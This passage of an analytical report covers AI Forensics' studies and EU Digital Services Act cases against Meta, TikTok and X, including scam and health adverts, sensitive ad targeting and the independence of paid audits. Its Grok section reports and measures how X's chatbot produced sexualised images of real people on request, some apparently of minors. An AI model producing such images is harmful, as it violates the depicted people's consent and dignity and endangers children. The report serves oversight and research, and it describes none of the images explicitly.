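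In October 2025 Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue adverts in the EU. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta attributes the decision to the "operational challenges and legal uncertainties" of a separate EU regulation on political advertising, not to the DSA case. The ban makes detection more important, because any political advert that now appears is one Meta failed to stop. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap*, a study of four Facebook pages during Hungary's 2026 election, found that Meta often removed individual adverts fairly quickly but did not connect identical videos. One campaign continued from a page created overnight. AI Forensics had found the same weakness in 2024, when Meta would flag an advert but leave copies of it running.

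### Deceptive health adverts

In April 2025 AI Forensics turned to adverts for dubious medicines. Bouchaud, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *A Pill Hard To Swallow*, started from an archive of more than 450 million adverts and kept only texts that at least five different pages had published. They then searched these for words linked to particular illnesses. Adding up their separate searches gives the following totals:

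| Subject | Adverts | Times shown (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 7,598 | 96.5 |
| Joint pain | 2,637 | 43.5 |
| Diabetes | 2,480 | 17.7 |
| Prostate problems | 25,803 | 49.5 |
| Parasites | 3,164 | 18.6 |
| Sexual performance | 4,937 | 66.2 |
| Total | 46,619 | 292.0 |

The number of adverts is a poor guide to the harm. About a third of the adverts, 15,945, promoted a supposed tomato cure for prostate trouble, but they made up less than 1% of the times adverts were shown. The 292 million figure has the same weakness as the 38 million in the first study. The researchers call some of its underlying figures "reach", so the total probably adds up the accounts that saw each advert rather than counting every viewing.

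The study also does not show how many deceptive health adverts Meta stopped, because the researchers searched only for adverts that Meta had approved. They did not try to find every case, and they stress that they are not judging whether any advert was legally fraudulent.

The study's more useful evidence concerns features Meta designed. Meta let advertisers fill in the repository's advertiser and payer fields themselves, and many had typed gibberish such as "vdfvbdf". Advertisers could also display one web address and link to another. Some adverts appeared to link to *Le Monde* but led to a copy of the newspaper's site with an invented interview. Meta could fix both problems without judging whether a medical claim was true.

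AI Forensics had earlier found thousands of pornographic adverts that Meta had approved. To test whether Meta could have blocked them, the group uploaded the same images as ordinary posts, and Meta removed them automatically. For at least this type of content, Meta had a working filter but was not applying it effectively to adverts.

Reset Tech, listed above as Reset, later found the same kind of health advert on a larger scale. It collected more than 352,000 adverts for "clickbait cures" on Facebook and Google, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026). Meta replied that it was investigating and would remove any adverts that broke its rules.

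### The preliminary findings of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the case, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam adverts. The Commission considered that Meta had not properly assessed the risk or taken effective measures against it, and that Meta's description of the risk had barely changed over four annual risk assessments. It estimates that millions of scam adverts were shown billions of times in the EU.

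These findings are about scams, not Russian propaganda. The Commission's main example is adverts with faked images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. These adverts resemble the investment scams that made up the other large cluster in AI Forensics' 2024 study, which had a combined reach of 128 million accounts in ten countries in two months. Meta had acted on fewer than 0.1% of the adverts in that cluster. The Commission also wants Meta to establish who is behind each advert, for example by verifying advertisers. AI Forensics had documented the lack of such checks in both of its 2025 reports.

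The Commission's findings match AI Forensics' work well, but they also match work by other groups. CheckFirst had exposed the investment scams in 2023. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, presents the findings as following evidence that it supplied itself (*Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, 2026). In its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission credits public external evidence, Meta's replies, and complaints received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, but does not name AI Forensics or any other non-profit.

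Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The case remains open.

### The TikTok case

AI Forensics carried out two studies of TikTok in 2025, the test of the Research API and the study of election labels in Poland. Both came more than a year after the Commission opened its case.

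Either study could have informed later steps in the case, but only the API test closely matches one of them, the October 2025 preliminary findings on data access. The Commission's objections to TikTok's ad repository and addictive design concern things that neither study measured. The API test found thousands of adverts missing from a research tool, but that tool is separate from the repository. The Polish results are more directly relevant to TikTok's commitments under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

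## What did its studies of X show about risk assessments and audits?

AI Forensics' two main studies of X found problems that the company's own checks should have caught. In 2025 the group found advertisers targeting users with keywords about politics, religion and health, which X's rules forbid. In January 2026 it found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, was producing sexualised images on a large scale. X's published risk assessments had not mentioned Grok. Outsiders cannot see what X examined internally. The auditors X pays can, but reviews of the first paid audits are mostly critical.

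### The complaint about sensitive targeting

Facebook's and Instagram's ad repositories disclose only the age, gender and location that an advertiser chose, while X's also discloses some of the keywords. An advertiser can use a keyword to reach or exclude people who have recently searched for it, posted it or engaged with a post containing it.

For *When Personal Becomes Profitable*, Bouchaud (2025) exported the adverts that selected companies and institutions ran on X between September 2023 and May 2025, and checked their targeting keywords by hand. Bouchaud classed targeting as political if it used the name of a party or politician, and as health-related if it used the name of a drug or illness. TotalEnergies had excluded people who engaged with keywords about Green politicians, and McDonald's had excluded people by keywords about its own trade union, antidepressants and suicide. According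 to AI Forensics' summary of the study, Dell had targeted people by keywords about medicines, sexual orientation and faith.

The European Commission was among the advertisers. In September 2023 its home affairs department ran nine adverts in four countries for a proposed law that would let authorities read online chats. X showed them about 2.2 million times. The department excluded people interested in many subjects, including Christianity, Marine Le Pen and Viktor Orbán. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, found that the Commission had targeted people illegally. The decision did not cover X's duties under the DSA.

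Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. It is debatable whether matching keywords counts. Someone who posts about Le Pen may oppose her, and a fast-food company may have decent reasons not to advertise to people who post about suicide. European data protection authorities have partly answered the first objection by advising that sorting users by supposed political belief counts even if the guess is wrong. But it is still unclear whether a keyword match sorts anyone by belief. The case for a breach is stronger for the ready-made audiences that X offered advertisers, one of which was labelled "Political affiliation" followed by the name of Le Pen's party.

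AI Forensics also built a website where users could upload their own X data and see how advertisers had targeted them. The uploaded data revealed gaps in the repository. For two adverts about a planned French nuclear reactor, which X had shown a total of 8.9 million times, the repository listed only neutral keywords such as "nuclear reactor". Users' data showed that the advertiser had also targeted people resembling the followers of several French politicians. *A Year Under the DSA*, a peer-reviewed study of several platforms, likewise found that repositories' targeting data was incomplete and sometimes misattributed.

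X did not give AI Forensics automated access to the repository, so Bouchaud had to choose advertisers one by one. The study therefore shows that X allowed this targeting, but not how common it was.

On 14 July 2025, AI Forensics and eight other groups complained to the Digital Services Coordinators of France, Germany and the Netherlands, according to EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025). The others were EDRi (a network of digital rights groups), the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, Entropy, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, Global Witness, the Panoptykon Foundation, Bits of Freedom and VoxPublic. Their joint statement, CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025), also calls on the Commission to investigate.

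No authority appears to have announced a decision on the complaint. X's EU base is in Ireland, so the three coordinators could not rule on the complaint themselves. Neither the Commission's December 2025 fine nor its 2026 case against X concerns Article 26(3).

### What the Grok study measured

Grok is made by xAI, which has the same owner as X. X users can mention Grok's account in a post, and Grok replies publicly underneath. In late 2025, growing numbers of users asked it to undress people in photographs.

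On 2 January 2026, AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images it had generated, all from 25 December to 1 January. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify the images by the apparent age and gender of the people shown, and by whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. Of the images, 53% showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the check rules out only large errors by Gemini.

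In 2% of the study's images, or about 400, someone appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these images were not sexualised. Bouchaud found 30 among them that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. In one documented case, a teenager posted a picture of herself, other users replied with requests for sexualised or degrading versions, and Grok produced them.

About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly always to somebody else's post, which suggests that many users were altering strangers' photographs, though the study did not directly measure consent. The 95% figure also covers every kind of request, and only about a quarter of the posts clearly asked for an image. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), wrongly describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images. It also states that 83% of the people making requests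 appeared to be male, without mentioning that fewer than a third of them had a face in their profile picture.

Bouchaud makes no claim about images outside the sample and offers no legal assessment. The sample can be used to estimate the share of Grok's images that were sexualised, but not their total number. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, estimated the total at 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. CCDH also published an estimate of three million sexualised images, according to LexisNexis' *EU opens probe into Musk’s Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026).

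*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites CCDH's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which would be less than 1% of the three million. In AI Forensics' sample, the 30 images of girls and young women were about 0.3% of those showing minimal attire. The definitions differ, but in both cases the images seem to be a small share of a very large total.

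By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, which may also explain the fall. Verified users made only 22% of the images before that date and nearly all of them afterwards, and they may have asked for different things. The fall therefore does not show how well any filter worked. On 20 January, Grok could still produce sexualised images of people.

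### The Commission's case

The Commission opened formal proceedings three weeks after AI Forensics published its study, but it had been asking X about Grok for months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | The Commission asks X for information about Grok, including antisemitic posts it made in mid-2025 |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation into sexual deepfakes |
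| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its study |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK regulator, opens an investigation |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings |

The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It is also checking whether X did a separate risk assessment before introducing features that could greatly change those risks. The risks "seem to have materialised", according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The fuller announcement, which IT-Online reprinted, does not name AI Forensics.

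On the same day, the Commission widened its 2023 investigation of X's recommender system to cover the company's planned switch to a Grok-based system. X responded to the new case by pointing to its statement of 14 January, according to The News' *EU investigates Musk's X over whether Grok breached rules*. In that statement, X had announced limits on image editing and a block on generating images of people in revealing clothing in places where this is illegal.

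The case still appears to be open. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle treated its outcome as undecided and argued that it would test the whole system of risk assessment. She expects the Commission to struggle with disinformation or addictive design if it cannot act on child sexual abuse images, which are clearly illegal.

### Who should answer for a built-in chatbot?

In its published risk assessment, X named generative AI as a significant source of risk for illegal content, disinformation and fundamental rights, but did not name Grok. Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in any of X's three annual reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

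Some of the safeguards X listed were also a poor fit for a chatbot. For example, X matches uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. X also labels manipulated media, which does little to help the person shown.

Grok is also available on its own website and app, and in January 2026 the DSA did not cover either. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported images of suspected minors to French regulators and Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles such reports. The brief does not explain how AI Forensics chose the conversations, so they are better evidence of what Grok could produce than of how most people used it. They still support the group's concern that pressure under the DSA could make X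 safer while the same company offered worse material elsewhere.

AI Forensics wants the Commission to make clear that a company whose AI model is built into a very large platform shares the duty to reduce the risks. It gives four reasons why this should apply to Grok. Users did not have to trick Grok into producing the images, so the misuse was foreseeable. Grok has live access to information about current events and public figures, which makes it more useful for harassment. X gives Grok's output an immediate audience. X and xAI can easily coordinate because they have the same owner.

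The proposal is also less necessary in this case because X and Grok share an owner. The Commission already describes Grok as a tool developed by the provider of X, so the existing duty falls on the company that develops the model. The proposal would matter more if a platform used a model from an unrelated supplier. But Article 34 places the duty on the designated service, so guidance alone might not bind the supplier.

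The Commission could also designate a chatbot in its own right, as it did with ChatGPT in August 2026. This may not work for Grok's website and app. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in late 2025, apparently worldwide, and more than half of them would have to be in the EU for Grok to reach the threshold of 45 million.

Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Under the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, xAI has signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code that lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as risks. AI Forensics wants the EU's AI Office to investigate whether xAI kept to that chapter. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the week Vergnolle wrote. AI Forensics objects that an EU directive on violence against women requires countries to criminalise sexual deepfakes only if someone makes them available to many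 people. It wants national laws to cover images that never leave the app.

### Can a company's paid auditor be independent?

In 2023 AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch warned the Commission that the audits required by Article 37 might not be independent. The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, which is known as a second-party audit. AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* summarises their argument that an auditor may be lenient to keep a lucrative client, as has happened in financial auditing. The two groups contrast this with their own third-party audits, in which the investigator has no contract with the company.

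They asked that auditors consider evidence from outside researchers, including those without official vetting. They also wanted stricter control over what companies remove from published audit reports, access to the full reports for vetted researchers, and third-party auditors whose funding does not depend on the platforms. Both groups do this kind of work and stood to benefit, though that does not make the warning wrong.

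X's first audit both supports and complicates their argument. FTI Consulting was unusually critical of X, even though X was paying it for the audit. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed the first audits of all 19 services and found that only X received negative opinions on assessing and reducing systemic risk. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it.

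X refused to act on these findings, saying that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, for the second audit. BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating, in line with guidance from an industry group BDO belongs to. FTI had ignored that guidance.

Albert suggests that X chose BDO because it could expect the firm to withhold its opinion. X's motive is unproven, and some EU rules on other kinds of audit require companies to change auditors periodically. But only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditor between the two rounds. X's case also shows that a company can escape a critical auditor by hiring another, without putting any pressure on the first. According to the European Commission, X must carry out in full any recommendations from the separate audit of its action plan on data access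 and advertising.

### What the published audits examined

Auditors also withheld opinions on platforms other than X. In the first round, they gave no opinion on the main systemic-risk duties for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, because the Commission was already investigating compliance with those duties. They explained that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this, and points out that an audit should be most useful for duties under investigation.

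The accounting firm EY left 14 provisions out of its audit of Facebook. KPMG left six out of its audit of TikTok, including Article 40(12) on researchers' access to public data. A few months after that audit came out, AI Forensics tested TikTok's Research API and produced evidence on a question KPMG had declined to answer.

When auditors did give an opinion on systemic risk, they mostly checked procedures. They looked for documents, assigned responsibilities and a link between each risk and a safeguard, but rarely judged whether the company had identified the right risks. Albert found that at least three audits recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but auditors avoided judging whether a particular feature should have had one. The Commission is now asking whether Grok should have had its own assessment.

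Auditors also let the companies interpret much of the law. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no legal opinions, and EY relied on Meta's definitions of vague terms. EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give assurance about the design or operation of algorithms. Auditors may have done more than they published, since the public versions of their reports leave out confidential technical details. That is one reason AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch wanted researchers to see the full reports.

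*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors checked compliance with the ban on sensitive targeting at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY noted that YouTube advertisers could not select sensitive categories, and that Facebook and Instagram advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok's system blocked forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal whether advertisers were reaching the same people by using permitted terms. AI Forensics' study of X shows why it helps to look at real adverts, since advertisers there used sensitive keywords despite X's rule against them.

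The risk assessments that auditors receive also have weaknesses. In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three years of assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It found vague descriptions of risk, irrelevant or missing data and little attention to differences between EU countries. Many of the assessments ran to more than 100 pages.

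In its preliminary findings on scam adverts, the European Commission suggests that Meta's risk assessments should use the "best available evidence and scientific information" on scammers' tactics. This is close to AI Forensics' demand that outside evidence count, but it applies to the company's risk assessment, not the audit.

### What only paid auditors can see

The best argument for paid audits is that a company must give its auditor all relevant data, while AI Forensics usually has to infer how a system works from what appears on the screen. EY, for example, inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system and compared them with the public description. Outsiders could not have done that, or discovered that X was unable to produce its assessment of data-related risks.

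Audits also reveal internal rules. Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook interprets handling an appeal "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours, and that it suspends users for repeatedly posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for just 24 hours. Outsiders can use these definitions to check whether Facebook meets its own standards and to debate whether those standards are strict enough.

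Solarova and colleagues propose that paid auditors also use simulated users, much like AI Forensics' test accounts. The Commission's audit rules already require tests when an auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues that substantial criticism from outside groups should be enough to raise such doubts. On his reading, a study like AI Forensics' could oblige the auditor to run tests using access that AI Forensics lacks.

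Grok shows why both outside audits and audits with access to internal files are needed. AI Forensics could document what the chatbot produced and confirm that X's public report did not name it. But X may have assessed Grok in an unpublished document, and only the Commission or an auditor with access to X's files can check whether it did.
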